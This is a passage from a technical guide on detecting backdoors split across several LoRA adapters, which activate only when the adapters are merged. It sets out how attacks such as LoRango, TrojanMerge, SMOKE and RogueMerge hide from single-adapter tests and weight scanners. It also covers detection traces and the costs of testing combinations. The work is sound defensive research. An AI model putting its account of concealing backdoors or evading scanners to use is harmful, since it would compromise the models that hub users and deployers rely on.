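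The opposite sign, refusing too much, would not separate colluding adapters from honest ones, although training that holds refusals in place might produce it. Ding used a refusal classifier to count how often the model turned down harmless requests. All six colluding adapters raised the rate. On Llama3-8B, it rose from 1.3 per cent to 2.2 per cent with the mathematics adapter and 3.4 per cent with the other. But his benign coding adapter also raised it, to 2.1 per cent.

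An adapter's weights can contain evidence of a backdoor that its outputs do not show. When a user loads LoRango's Payload alone, its two branches cancel, so the output is about the same as it would be without them. Someone who examines only the images therefore cannot tell that the branches are there, but the file still contains their weights, which someone who knows what to look for might recognise.

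Even inspecting the weights may not reveal whether a developer had bad intentions. In the invented one-weight example for MergeBackdoor, an honest developer could happen to publish a model with w = 1. Its weights would be identical to those of the attacker's part, and it would be just as dangerous when merged with the other part, so no inspection of that file alone could distinguish the honest developer from the attacker. Weight scanners depend on real attacks leaving some further trace.

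### Internal margins

One possible trace is the partial fall in the loss on harmful answers that Ding found with either colluding adapter loaded alone.

Losses are far more sensitive than counts of harmful answers. A prohibited answer might be 100 tokens long, where tokens are the short pieces of text that a model generates one by one. If an adapter lowers the average loss on that answer by 0.1 per token, the answer becomes e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times more probable. It may still be so improbable that the model never gives it, in which case a benchmark that counts harmful answers with only that adapter loaded would show no change.

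A tester who measures how much an adapter lowers the loss on prohibited answers would also need a control, such as harmless answers of similar length and style. An adapter trained on clear, helpful answers may make all answers of that style more probable, including harmful ones. If the loss fell by 0.5 on the prohibited answers and by 0.4 on the harmless ones, only the difference of 0.1 would suggest an effect specific to harm. If it fell by only 0.05 on the harmless answers, the difference would be 0.45 and would deserve more attention.

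This is not yet a proven detector. Ding plotted the loss for one colluding pair and did not compare it with benign adapters. He also used harmful requests from the pair's training data, so a hub with different requests might find a smaller change. An attacker who expected the test could try to keep each adapter's loss near the base model's when it is loaded alone. MergeBackdoor suggests that this may be feasible, since its parts already behave normally on inputs with the trigger.

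### Tests that disturb an adapter

A tester can also change an adapter slightly to see how close it is to misbehaving, most simply by loading it at a higher coefficient. In the invented example of the style and mathematics adapters, loading one adapter at a coefficient of 2 gives a push of 1.2, the same as the pair, so the model would stop refusing even without the other adapter.

Testing an adapter at double strength takes little compute, but there is not much evidence that it works, and Ding measured adapters only up to full strength. His mathematics adapter lowered the attack success rate when he combined it with the coding adapter, so doubling it might make the model refuse more. Benign adapters may also damage a model at twice their intended strength. The method should not work on LoRango, because a doubled Payload still receives no code from its Signature and its branches still cancel.

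Fine-tuning an upload can also activate its dormant backdoor. Chen and colleagues found this when they tried fine-tuning as a defense against SMOKE, the attack that needs only one malicious upload and a benign partner. Fine-tuning the upload before merging activated the backdoor in the upload itself, and the backdoor then carried over into the merged model. This fits their account that the upload sits just inside the safety boundary, where even a small change to its weights can push it across.

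Although fine-tuning failed as a fix, it might be useful as a test. A hub could briefly fine-tune a copy of each upload and repeat the standalone tests on it, though for SMOKE the tester would still need the trigger. The hub should not publish the fine-tuned copy as a cleaned version, since fine-tuning may have activated an inactive backdoor.

### Unusual structure in the file

LoRango's implants make each adapter file larger. They increase the parameter count from 5.80 to 6.40 million (about 10 per cent) on SDXL, and from 3.78 to 4.11 million (about 9 per cent) on Stable Diffusion v1.5. A hub can check whether an adapter's size fits its advertised layout, though it would not have the benign original for comparison.

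The benign SDXL adapters have rank 4 in the attention layers, and each unit of rank takes 1.45 million parameters. A file with 6.40 million parameters would therefore have a rank of 4.4, but rank must be a whole number, so the file must contain something besides a uniform attention adapter. An inspector could identify the addition from the file's list of matrices, because the implants change the feed-forward gates in only four to eight layers, depending on the attack.

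Such a layout is a reason to inspect an adapter more closely, but it does not prove that the adapter is malicious, because training software lets honest users choose which layers to adapt and give them different ranks. An attacker could also lower the rank of the useful part to make room for the implant, or add harmless updates to the other feed-forward layers until the layout looked ordinary. A size limit would be even less useful against Ding's adapters, which have one rank throughout and no separate implant.

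TrojanMerge may leave a trace that is harder to remove, because the trace comes from the attack's own safety constraint. This constraint keeps the direction of a layer's response to harmful requests unchanged. Suppose the original response is (3, 4) and the hidden part changes it by (−0.6, −0.8). The change points in the opposite direction to the original response, so the cosine of the angle between them is −1. An ordinary update might change the response by (0.5, −0.2), which gives a cosine of about 0.26. A tester who has the original model could calculate this cosine over many harmful requests and look for values unusually close to 1 or −1.

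Li and colleagues do not report how closely their hidden parts meet the constraint or what values ordinary fine-tuning produces, so the method remains untested. An attacker cannot easily avoid it by dropping the constraint, because the models no longer concealed the attack when Li and colleagues did so. But an attacker could add the hidden part to a model that has also had ordinary fine-tuning. The tester would then measure a mixture of both changes, and its direction might not look unusual.

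### Training a scanner on split adapters

As of October 2026, no published work appears to have trained a classifier on the separate parts of split backdoors. PEFTGuard's failure on Ding's adapters therefore leaves open whether a scanner trained on such examples would recognise them.

A convincing experiment would need many pairs for each base model and rank, along with benign adapters trained for the same advertised tasks. Without the benign adapters, the classifier might learn to recognise Shakespearean style instead of collusion. The researchers would also have to test the classifier on an attack left out of training. Success on new pairs from Ding's method would be little evidence that it can detect MergeBackdoor, whose parts need not have any particular arithmetic relation to each other.

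Publishing the scanner would help attackers too. They could run it on their own adapters and upload only those that passed, or train the adapters to get a low score. A hub could keep its scanner private, but an attacker could still learn about it from which uploads the hub rejected.

Even a good scanner would produce many false alarms if split backdoors are rare. Suppose that 20 of a hub's 10,000 adapters belong to split backdoors, and that a scanner catches 90 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the others. It would flag 18 malicious adapters and about 100 harmless ones. The hub could not fairly remove all 118, but it could test them in combinations before testing the other adapters.

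Single-scan results are also useful in those later tests. If the hub has stored them along with the base model's results, the four-run difference for a new pair requires only one more run, with both adapters loaded. The prompts, random noise and coefficients must match across the four runs, so a hub that expects users to average pairs should scan each adapter at half strength as well as full strength.

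## Count the combinations

Each new pair takes one more run to test, so the number of runs needed to test every combination depends mostly on how many combinations there are. That number is far larger for a hub with thousands of adapters than for a user who loads three.

### Pairs, triples and all subsets

Each of N adapters that fit the same base model can pair with N − 1 others. Multiplying N by N − 1 counts every pair twice, so there are N(N − 1)/2 pairs. The same reasoning gives N(N − 1)(N − 2)/6 triples. The table applies these formulas to a hub with 10,000 compatible adapters, assuming that each test occupies one graphics processor (GPU) for one minute.

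| What the hub tests | Number of tests | Time on one GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Single adapters | 10,000 | 7 days |
| Pairs | 49,995,000 | 95 years |
| Triples | 166,616,670,000 | 317,000 years |
| Sets of four | about 416 trillion | 792 million years |
| All subsets | 2^10,000, a number with 3,011 digits | beyond any computer |

With 1,000 GPUs, a hub could test all the pairs in about 35 days, but testing all the triples would still take 317 years. At an assumed price of 2 dollars per GPU-hour, the pairs would cost about 1.7 million dollars and the triples about 5.6 billion. Testing all the pairs is therefore feasible for a large company, but testing all the triples is not.

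Pair testing also has to continue as new adapters arrive. Each upload forms 10,000 new pairs, which take one GPU about a week to test. A hub that accepted one compatible adapter a day would need seven GPUs running constantly, and a hub that accepted 200 a day would need about 1,400. Each upload also forms 49,995,000 new triples, which would take another 95 GPU-years to test.

A hub that tests a random 1 per cent of the pairs uses almost a GPU-year and has only a 1 per cent chance of testing the one pair that an attacker uploaded.

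### How long one test takes

One minute is a convenient assumption, and real tests can take longer. In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) needed about three minutes to give 50 school mathematics questions to a merged model with 8 billion parameters on a single A6000 workstation GPU. At three minutes per test, the 49,995,000 pairs would take 285 GPU-years. At the same speed, 400 HarmBench requests, the number Ma and colleagues used, would take 24 minutes per pair, or about 2,300 GPU-years in total. These figures would fall with faster hardware and rise with longer answers.

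A hub could save time by starting with a very short test. Ding's colluding pair on Llama3-8B gave harmful answers to 60.5 per cent of HarmBench requests, so five requests chosen at random would produce at least one harmful answer about 99 per cent of the time. But the base model alone answered 5.6 per cent of the requests, so it would also produce at least one harmful answer about a quarter of the time. The hub would need a stricter rule than "one harmful answer" and a longer second test for the pairs that failed the first. If the first test wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of the pairs, about 500,000 harmless pairs would go on to the second, adding about 23 GPU-years at 24 minutes per pair.

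Tests of image generators are harder to shorten. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services*, analysed records from a commercial image generator run by Alibaba. A request with two adapters took 40.4 seconds on average, so a one-minute test covers little more than one request.

Attacks with an input trigger take even more compute to detect. A hub that tried 100 candidate phrases on every pair, at one minute per phrase, would need about 9,500 GPU-years and could still miss the trigger.

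### Whether the number grows exponentially

Ding argues that exhaustively scanning a hub of 10,000 adapters is computationally intractable, and supports this with 2^N, the number of all subsets. That number includes sets of 5,000 adapters, which nobody would load. If users load at most k adapters, the hub only has to scan sets of up to k, and for a fixed k the number of these sets grows roughly as N^k. Ding gives this rate himself, N² for pairs and N^k for larger sets, immediately before using 2^N.

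Adding one adapter to a hub of 10,000 doubles the number of possible subsets, 2^N, but increases the number of pairs by only 0.02 per cent. Doubling the size of the hub multiplies the number of pairs by about four and the number of triples by about eight.

Ding's experiments also support using the smaller formula, since he found that an attacker does best with two or three adapters. A hub defending against such an attacker has to consider pairs and triples, not every possible subset.

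His conclusion still holds for triples, though not for the reason he gives. Their number does not grow exponentially, but with 10,000 adapters there are already far too many to test. Limiting the stack size helps little if the limit is generous. A limit of six adapters still leaves about 1.4 × 10²¹ combinations, which is far fewer than 2^10,000 but just as impossible to test. "Intractable" is too strong for pairs. Testing them all is expensive but possible, so a hub that leaves them untested has chosen not to spend the money.

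All these figures are based on one test per combination. A test with several adapters loaded covers many pairs at once, so a hub may need fewer tests than there are pairs.

### Only adapters for the same base model combine

The total of 49,995,000 pairs counts every pairing of the 10,000 adapters, but an adapter trained for one base model usually does not fit another. If the 10,000 adapters divide evenly among 20 base models, each base model has 500 adapters and 124,750 pairs, which makes 2,495,000 pairs in all. At one minute each, these pairs take less than five GPU-years instead of 95. The number of triples falls about 400-fold, to 414,170,000, but they would still take almost 800 GPU-years.

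An even division is the most favourable case because it gives the fewest pairs. If one popular base model had 5,000 of the adapters, it alone would have 12,497,500 pairs, five times as many as the whole evenly divided hub. How heavily adapters are concentrated on popular base models therefore matters more than the total number of files.

No exact count of adapters appears to have been published. *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026) gives only "hundreds of thousands" on Hugging Face, the same phrase that Lelle uses. Totals are easier to find for models of all kinds. Hugging Face (2026) reports that it had more than 2 million public models in 2025, and its model list had reached 2,977,069 by June 2026.

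The figures for individual base models have the same weakness. Constellation Research, quoting a Hugging Face report, gives 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models and 82,506 of Google's. It also reports 180 to 210 new Qwen repositories a day in the first seven months of 2026. But a derivative can be an adapter, a complete fine-tuned model or a compressed copy, and many Qwen models cannot share adapters with one another. These figures show which families are popular, but they cannot be used in the formula for pairs.

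*The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* reports 958 public adapters for Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct, the base model with the most public adapters at the time of the experiments. This count excludes adapters with no licence information, unusual settings or faulty weights. Users can still load many of the excluded adapters, so the true number of compatible adapters is higher.

Image hubs have far larger groups. According to *A LoRA is Worth a Thousand Pictures* (2024), the image-model site Civitai had over 225,000 adapters and similar add-ons in May 2025, and 97 per cent of them were LoRA adapters. A quarter of the LoRA adapters, about 55,000, were for variants of SDXL, and Stable Diffusion v1.5 was even more popular. These shares have probably changed as newer image generators have come into use.

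Some image models have fewer adapters. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) describes a collection of 63,288 image adapters from a large hosting platform. Qwen-Image, a newer generator, accounted for 1.5 per cent of those with a recorded base model, so the collection included at most about 950 adapters for it.

The next table gives the testing time for groups of these sizes, again at one minute per test. The first row is for a small company's collection.

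| Adapters for one base model | Pairs | Time on one GPU | Triples | Time on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,950 | 3.4 days | 161,700 | 112 days |
| 500 (10,000 divided among 20 base models) | 124,750 | 87 days | 20,708,500 | 39 years |
| 958 (filtered Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct collection) | 458,403 | 318 days | about 146 million | 278 years |
| About 55,000 (SDXL on Civitai, May 2025) | about 1.5 billion | 2,800 years | about 27 trillion | 52 million years |

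Testing every pair in the filtered Llama collection would take less than a year on one GPU, or about three days on 100. Testing every pair is therefore realistic for some language models on public hubs, but not for a large image hub.

### Whether the base-model filter can be trusted

A hub can divide its adapters by base model only if it knows which base model each one needs. Aharon and colleagues searched Hugging Face for adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and took a random sample of 40 results for each. Of the 80 adapters, 62 loaded properly, and 41 of those (66 per cent) named a base model other than the one searched for in their settings. Another common fault was a weight update so close to zero that the adapter did almost nothing.

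Only six of the 80 adapters passed both checks, all of them for Llama. The 40 Llama results could form 780 pairs, but the six that passed form only 15. The 40 Mistral results form none, because most were for version 0.1 or 0.2. The sample follows Hugging Face's search ranking, so it reflects what a user would find by searching better than it reflects the hub as a whole. The check also compares names as text, so it could count a renamed or compressed copy of the right base model as a mismatch. The true share of mismatches may therefore be lower than 66 per cent.

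However, an adapter for the wrong version often loads without an error, because successive versions have matrices of the same shape. Aharon and colleagues added a Llama 3 adapter to a merge of four Llama 3.1 adapters, and the merged model's score on school mathematics problems fell from 61.5 to 38.1 per cent. A comparison of outputs on ten short prompts had not distinguished this adapter from suitable ones. The filter therefore removes a pair from the count only if the platform refuses to load it. An attacker can also write any base model's name in the settings file, and so avoid testing by a hub that uses the name to skip tests.

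Near-zero adapters need similar care. Aharon and colleagues measured the size of each adapter's update as a single number, which was 0.02 for one adapter and at least 1.07 for the four ordinary ones. Adding the small adapter to the merge changed the mathematics score by only 0.3 points. A hub could reasonably skip such an adapter when testing combinations at ordinary coefficients. But a user who loaded it at a coefficient of 50 would raise its size to 1.0, so the exemption makes sense only where the platform limits coefficients.

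### Coefficients, merge methods and versions

The result of testing a pair of adapters also depends on the coefficients and the merge method. Aharon and colleagues tried the coefficients −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 for each of their four adapters. A coefficient of 0 removes the adapter, which leaves three choices for each adapter in a pair and nine settings for the pair. If users can also choose between addition, TIES, DARE and one other method, each pair has 36 versions. Testing every version of every pair from 10,000 adapters would take about 1.8 billion tests and 3,400 GPU-years.

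These settings have large effects on ordinary skills. When Aharon and colleagues added the four Llama adapters at full strength, the mathematics score fell from 70.7 to 60.3 per cent. The score was 70.5 per cent at half strength, 71.2 with TIES and 62.2 with DARE. These scores measure ability rather than safety, but Li and colleagues found that TrojanMerge's attack success rate was comparably sensitive to merge settings.

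A hub also cannot assume that users will use only positive coefficients. On 200 practice problems, the merged model scored highest when the mathematics adapter had a coefficient of −0.5, reaching 49.0 per cent compared with 40.5 for full-strength addition. Aharon and colleagues found this by changing one adapter's coefficient at a time, which took 16 tests. Testing every combination of four coefficients for four adapters would have taken 256.

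With some merge methods, the result also depends on the order in which the adapters are merged. Aharon and colleagues tested one that removes from each new update whatever overlaps with the updates already merged. The first adapter keeps its whole update, and later ones lose part of theirs. Four adapters can therefore produce up to 24 different models, one for each merge order.

A pair of adapters that passed a test on one version of a base model still needs testing on the next version. Each base model needs its own test, so a pair that people use on 18 base models needs 18 tests. In the records from Alibaba, 88 of the 874 adapters appeared with three or more base models, and five of those 88 appeared with at least 18.

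A hub can benefit from testing only part of this range. Testing each pair twice, once as an average and once as a full sum, doubles the compute for 10,000 adapters to about 190 GPU-years.

### One user's stack

A user who always loads the same three adapters with the same settings needs to test only that combination, not combinations with the thousands of other adapters on the hub. If there is a problem, the user may run more tests to find out which adapter caused it.

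The number grows if the user can switch adapters on and off. Five adapters have 2⁵ = 32 subsets. One of these is empty and five contain a single adapter, which leaves 26 combinations of two or more. At one minute each on one GPU, testing them takes less than half an hour. Ten adapters have 1,013 combinations, which take about 17 hours, and twenty have 1,048,555, which take about two years.

The exponential formula applies here because the user can load any subset of the adapters. Fixing the stack, or allowing only a few approved subsets, reduces the number of combinations.

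### The combinations that people request

A platform that runs adapters for its users receives a list of adapters with each request, so it can count the distinct combinations that occur. A hub that distributes files usually cannot observe what people load on their own computers.

The Alibaba records, which cover 24 days in November and December 2024, are the best public evidence of what such a platform receives. Of the 68,195 processing records, 77.7 per cent used no adapter, 20.7 per cent used one and 1.6 per cent (1,090 records) used several. Of the records with several adapters, 754 used two, 277 used three and 59 used four to six.

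The 874 adapters could form 381,501 pairs, which one GPU would take about 265 days to test at one minute each. But 1,090 records can contain at most 1,090 different combinations, so the platform could have tested all of them in about 18 hours at the same rate, even if no combination had occurred twice. Many did recur, and in 85.8 per cent of the records with several adapters, every pair was one that occurred repeatedly.

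Zhang and colleagues state that more than 99.8 per cent of possible pairs never occur together. That figure comes from 274 frequently used adapters and ignores pairs that appeared together only once or twice, although even one occurrence matters for a security test. The number of adapters in each record gives a safer estimate. A record with two adapters contains one pair, a record with three contains three pairs, and so on up to 15 pairs for six adapters. Together, the records contain 2,033 pairs, including repeats. Even if all of these were different, more than 99.4 per cent of the 381,501 possible pairs would never have appeared.

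Popular adapters did not combine freely either. The 50 most-used adapters could form 1,225 pairs, but only 36 of these pairs ever appeared.

These records cover one image service over less than a month, almost two years ago. There appear to be no comparable public figures for language models, other image platforms or people who merge adapters at home. On average, more than half of the ten most requested base models had dropped out of the top ten 12 hours later, so a platform would have to keep testing new combinations. An attacker can also make a previously unrequested pair common by recommending that people use the two adapters together.

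Platforms for language models may hold many adapters without combining any. According to *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025), typical systems keep thousands of adapters on their servers, and one unnamed company uses hundreds across its products. Such a server can save time by processing requests for different adapters in the same batch, but each request still passes through its own adapter, so batching doesn't combine adapters in the way a split backdoor requires. If the company let its services combine adapters and had 500 for one base model, it could test all 124,750 pairs in less than a day on 100 GPUs.

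Automatic selection removes most of this advantage. *LoRA on the Go* selects 20 adapters for each input, so even a collection of 100 adapters would allow about 5 × 10²⁰ possible sets. A platform using such a method cannot list its combinations in advance, and few may ever recur exactly. To test every combination, the platform would first have to restrict what the selector can choose.

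## Choose which combinations to test

Users load only a small fraction of the possible combinations, so a defender can protect many users without testing every pair. The defender can test a combination when someone requests it, predict which combinations people will use and test those, load many adapters in one test, or forbid most combinations.

### Test a combination when someone requests it

A platform that runs adapters for its users can test each combination the first time a user requests it, then reuse the stored result for later requests. At the rate in Alibaba's records, about 45 requests a day for several adapters at once, testing would occupy one GPU for at most 45 minutes a day.

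Each stored result has to identify exactly what the platform will load, so the platform should store it under cryptographic hashes of the base model and of every adapter's weights and settings, together with the coefficients and the merge method. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, and it changes whenever the contents do. File names are less reliable because a publisher can replace a file and keep its name. The platform should also include the random seed for DARE and the merge order for methods that depend on it.

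The record should also include the numerical precision of the base model. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) describes a malicious adapter that behaves normally on a full-precision model but changes selected decisions once the owner quantizes the model (stores its weights with fewer bits). The attacker does not need to know which quantization settings the owner will choose. Adapters that pass testing at 16 bits may therefore still be unsafe in a 4-bit deployment.

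If users can set two adapters' coefficients to any hundredth from 0.01 to 1, each pair of adapters has 10,000 possible settings, and the platform will rarely be able to reuse a stored test result. Rounding the coefficients to tenths, from 0.1 to 1, reduces this to 100 settings, but the platform must then load the adapters with the rounded values, not only store those values. It also should not assume that neighbouring settings behave alike, since TrojanMerge's attack success rate rose sharply near a scale of 0.6.

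When a user first requests a new combination, testing it before answering makes the user wait, but answering at once and testing in the background may let a backdoor work before the test finds it. A reasonable compromise is to run a short test before the first answer and a longer one afterwards. The platform also needs to limit new combinations per account, because an attacker who requested 10,000 of them would occupy a GPU for a week.

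All this requires control over loading the adapters. A platform that runs the model can refuse a request first, but a hub that only hosts files sees at most two downloads, perhaps weeks apart. The hub could offer a lookup service that users' software sends the hashes to before loading. But this would protect only people whose software used it, and it would reveal to the hub what they run. If users upload finished merges, the hub can test them like any other upload.

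### Rank combinations by likely joint use

A hub therefore has to guess which adapters people will combine, and so does the attacker. 10,000 adapters can form 49,995,000 pairs, and a stack of three adapters contains three of them. If users chose their three adapters at random, about one stack in 16.7 million would contain the attacker's pair. With a million such stacks a year, the backdoor would activate about once in 17 years.

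An attacker therefore has to get people to combine the two adapters. Ding expects attackers to present their adapters as a set of complementary tools, or to use the model cards, where publishers describe their files, to recommend combining them. He calls on defenders to prioritise high-risk merges but does not propose a way to rank them.

A hub can search for signs of such steering, including model cards that link to other adapters, suites from one publisher, and example workflows that load several files. This search should yield few enough pairs to test. If the average model card named two other adapters, a hub with 10,000 adapters would have at most 20,000 such pairs, which one GPU could test in two weeks. If every publisher had five adapters, pairs from the same publisher would add another 20,000.

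Attackers can also exploit existing demand for certain combinations. *RogueMerge* (Zhang, He et al., 2026) gives the example of a Japanese mathematics model whose makers merged community models chosen for their skill in the language or the subject. An attacker who published a good adapter for each skill would not have to recommend combining them. A hub should therefore also rank pairs by how many users download both. Suppose each of two adapters reaches 1 per cent of 100,000 users. If people chose them independently, about ten would download both. If 600 do, the hub should test the pair, even if the reason might be innocent.

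Joint downloads also help when an attacker hides the link between adapters. The attacker can evade a search by publisher by using two accounts, and can recommend the pair in a forum or video outside the hub, but people who follow that advice will still download both adapters. However, this signal appears only after people have started using the pair, and a small group of victims may never stand out. An attacker who wants to compromise one company needs only one download of each file, so ranking pairs by joint downloads defends only against attacks that spread. Nobody appears to have measured how well any such ranking finds split backdoors.

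### A malicious adapter keyed to a popular benign one

Ranking combinations by recommendations would fail if the attacker needed to publish only one adapter. The other could be a popular adapter from an honest publisher. Many users would already have it, so no model card would need to recommend using the two together.

As of October 2026, no published work appears to have built an adapter that activates only when combined with one particular benign adapter. SMOKE comes close, since its single upload is inactive alone and works with benign partners, but the attacker prepares it for partners in general. *RogueMerge* also describes a single malicious upload designed for unknown partners. In tests on more than 170 merged language models, its success rates were 100 per cent for backdoors and 80 per cent for jailbreaks, compared with 20 per cent for earlier attacks. Because both attacks are designed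 to work with many partners, a tester does not have to find one special partner for either.

The closest example of keying to a specific public model comes from a different kind of merging. *When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies tools that copy vocabulary from one language model, the donor, to another, the base. To copy a token, these tools express its donor vector as a weighted sum of the donor's vectors for tokens that both models share, then apply the same weights to the base model's vectors for those shared tokens.

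The attacker adds a token to the donor model. The token's vector is a weighted sum of the vectors of shared tokens, with weights chosen to make the sum negligible in the donor but large in the base model. Suppose two shared tokens have the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 0.1) in the donor, and (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the base. With weights of 1 and −1, the new token's vector is (0, −0.1) in the donor but (1, −1) in the base, about 14 times as long. The donor rarely outputs the token, but the base model often does. Liu, Yu and colleagues demonstrated this on 65 pairs of models. They could target 13 base models from a single donor, though each needed its own added token.

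This attack shows that an attacker can prepare a file for a model that somebody else published, because the model's weights are public. The weights of popular adapters are also public, but the attack involves no adapters, so it does not show that keying to an adapter would work.

A hub can guard against this by testing each new upload with, say, the 100 most popular adapters for the same base model, because an attacker who relies on somebody else's adapter has good reason to choose a popular one. This takes 100 minutes per upload. As with LoRango, testing with only one standard partner would not be enough.

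### Load several adapters in one test

A test with m adapters loaded covers m(m − 1)/2 pairs. Dividing the total number of pairs, N(N − 1)/2, by this gives the smallest possible number of tests:

N(N − 1) / (m(m − 1))

For 10,000 adapters, at one minute per test, the minimum falls quickly as the pools grow:

| Adapters per test | Pairs per test | Minimum number of tests | Time on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
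| 2 | 1 | 49,995,000 | 95 years |
| 5 | 10 | 4,999,500 | 9.5 years |
| 10 | 45 | 1,111,000 | 2.1 years |
| 20 | 190 | 263,132 | 6 months |

To reach the minimum, the tester has to arrange the pools so that no pair occurs twice. Mathematicians call a collection of equal-sized sets in which every pair occurs at least once a covering design. Seven adapters, for example, form 21 pairs, and seven tests of three adapters cover them all exactly once:

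123, 145, 167, 246, 257, 347, 356

Perfect arrangements do not exist for every size, but a simple method takes less than twice the minimum number of tests. The hub divides its 10,000 adapters into 2,000 groups of five and tests every two groups together. Any two adapters are then tested together at least once, because they are either in the same group or in two groups that share a test. This takes 1,999,000 tests of ten adapters, or 3.8 GPU-years. The hub can test a new upload with the other 10,000 adapters nine at a time, in 1,112 tests instead of 10,000.

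Combinatorial software testing uses the same idea. Many faults appear only when two particular settings occur together, so testers choose a small number of configurations that include every pair of settings. For 10,000 options that can each be on or off, 17 configurations are enough to try all four states of every pair. But most of these configurations have about half the options on, and a language model with 5,000 adapters loaded would be useless. The number of tests stays high because a model can carry only a limited number of adapters at once.

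That limit also makes it impractical to test every triple. A pool of ten adapters contains 120 triples, so covering every triple among 10,000 adapters would take at least 1.39 billion tests and about 2,600 GPU-years.

### Why a pool can hide the harm

Pooling adapters works only if a split backdoor still activates when unrelated adapters are also loaded. *Pooled Screening for Synergistic Interactions Subject to Blocking and Noise* (Li, Precup and Perkins, 2014) analyses the same problem in biology, where researchers look for genes or drugs that have a strong effect only in combination. Pooling can make the search more efficient, but another gene or drug in the pool may hide a real interaction by counteracting its effect.

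Suppose each unrelated adapter has a one-in-five chance of masking a backdoor. A pool of five contains the attacker's pair and three unrelated adapters, so the backdoor remains visible with a probability of 0.8³, or 51 per cent. In a pool of ten, the probability is 0.8⁸, or 17 per cent. The larger pool is still slightly more efficient per test, because 17 per cent of its 45 pairs is 7.6, compared with 5.1 of the smaller pool's 10 pairs and 1 for a test of a single pair. But a hub that used pools of ten would miss any given backdoor about five times out of six. It could repeat the search with different groupings, but each repeat would take as many tests as the first.

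The chance of masking is unknown for most attacks. *LoRango* provides the most direct evidence. Its pairs still succeeded at least 87 per cent of the time with four unrelated adapters loaded, though one type of change fell to 69 per cent of its usual strength. Nobody appears to have run the same experiment with Colluding LoRA or with pools of ten.

Adding many adapters at full strength can also damage the model so much that the test results are uninformative. When Aharon and colleagues added four benign adapters, the share of programming problems the model solved fell from 62.8 to 44.5 per cent. A badly damaged model may answer harmful requests with nonsense, which a judge would count as safe, or it may stop refusing them even without an attack. The tester should therefore test every pool on some ordinary questions and discard the result if the model cannot answer them.

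One defective adapter in a pool of ten can spoil the test for all 45 pairs. If a tenth of a hub's adapters were for the wrong version of the base model, only 35 per cent of such pools would contain no such adapter. Aharon and colleagues recommend checking each adapter's declared base model and update size, which takes little computation and removes most defective files before the test. They acknowledge that passing these checks is no evidence that an adapter is free of backdoors.

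Averaging avoids most of the damage but weakens the attack. TrojanMerge is strongest when each of its two parts has a coefficient of 0.5. In an average of five models, each part has a coefficient of 0.2. This corresponds to a scale of 0.4 in the experiments by Li and colleagues, where the attack had little effect. In an average of ten, the scale is 0.2. A hub that tested averaged pools would probably miss an attack that works when a user averages just the two models.

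A tester could instead load every adapter in the pool at a weight of 0.5, without dividing by the number of adapters. That gives a TrojanMerge pair its full effect and may leave the model usable. With their four adapters at 0.5, Aharon and colleagues measured 56.1 per cent on the programming problems and almost no loss in mathematics. Colluding LoRA may need full strength, so testing for it would require a second run, probably with smaller pools. Both runs should stack the adapters, because under TIES or a factor merge the other adapters would change the pair's contribution.

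### Restrict what users can combine

A platform can also allow fewer combinations, so that it can test them all. If it approves 50 adapters and allows up to three per request, users can form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples, which one GPU could test in about two weeks. The limit of three may not inconvenience many people, since few requests in Alibaba's records exceeded it.

Another rule would allow only one outside adapter per request, alone or with the platform's own. No user could then load both halves of a split backdoor together, even if an attacker uploaded both. If the platform keeps its own adapters' weights private, an attacker will also struggle to tailor an upload to one of them. The platform still has to test each outside adapter with its own adapters, because an attack like SMOKE does not require the attacker to know the partner adapter.

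Allowing combinations only from trusted publishers takes less testing but requires knowing who made each file. Lelle points out that someone who downloads an adapter from a public hub cannot independently verify who made it. They also cannot verify how the publisher trained it. LoRATK's re-uploaded adapters take advantage of this. A platform that trusts a publisher should therefore approve specific files by their hashes and test again when the publisher releases a new version. Trusting a publisher is also of limited use if users can combine its adapters with anyone else's.

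People use public hubs for their variety, and an allowlist reduces it by shutting out new publishers, most of whom are honest. Restrictions may also lead users who cannot get the combination they want to download the adapters and merge them at home without any test. A hub that only hosts files cannot prevent this and can at most mark which combinations it has tested.

### A plan for a hub, a platform and a single user

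A hub with 10,000 adapters for one base model and 200 uploads a day could test each upload with the 100 most popular adapters and with 15 others that come from the same publisher or appear in the model card. Testing each pair both as an average and as a full sum would require 46,000 tests a day, which would occupy 32 GPUs and cost about 1,500 dollars a day at 2 dollars per GPU-hour. Testing every upload this way with all 10,000 existing adapters would take about 2,800 GPUs.

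With four more GPUs, the hub could test all 1,999,000 pools of ten in about a year to look for pairs that its ranking had missed. It should treat a pool that tests clean as only weak evidence of safety. It should also publish the results of pair tests under the files' hashes, with the settings used. Trying many trigger phrases multiplies the computation, so the hub would have to do this only for the highest-ranked pairs.

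A platform with Alibaba's traffic is in a much better position, because it knows the settings and receives only about 45 requests a day that combine several adapters. One GPU could spend 24 minutes testing each, enough to generate about 35 pictures at that service's speed, and finish in 18 hours. The platform should run a shorter test before the first user gets a picture. Limiting requests to three adapters and rounding the coefficients would let it reuse more of the stored results. If its traffic grew too large for this, it could restrict combinations to an allowlist and continue to offer other adapters one at a time.

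A user with three adapters and fixed settings has one combination to test. A user who wants to switch the adapters on and off has four: the three pairs and the full set. At 24 minutes each, these take just over an hour and a half. The user should test the quantized model if they use it daily, keep copies of the tested files, and turn off automatic updates. Someone without the hardware or time to run these tests can load one adapter at a time, which prevents a split backdoor from activating but not an ordinary one.

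## Test a combination, find the adapters responsible and decide what to do

To test a combination, the tester compares its answers with those of the base model and of each adapter alone. The test requires few resources, but its result depends on the tester's choice of loading method, requests and alarm threshold.

### Run the combination as users will run it

The tester uses the same base model version, adapter files, coefficients, merge method and numerical precision as the deployment. The tester also includes the application's system prompt, because it can change which requests the model refuses.

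Testing a pair of adapters requires the same runs as the four-run difference, all with the same inputs and coefficients. In these runs, a language model should always choose its most probable next token so that the answers don't differ by chance.

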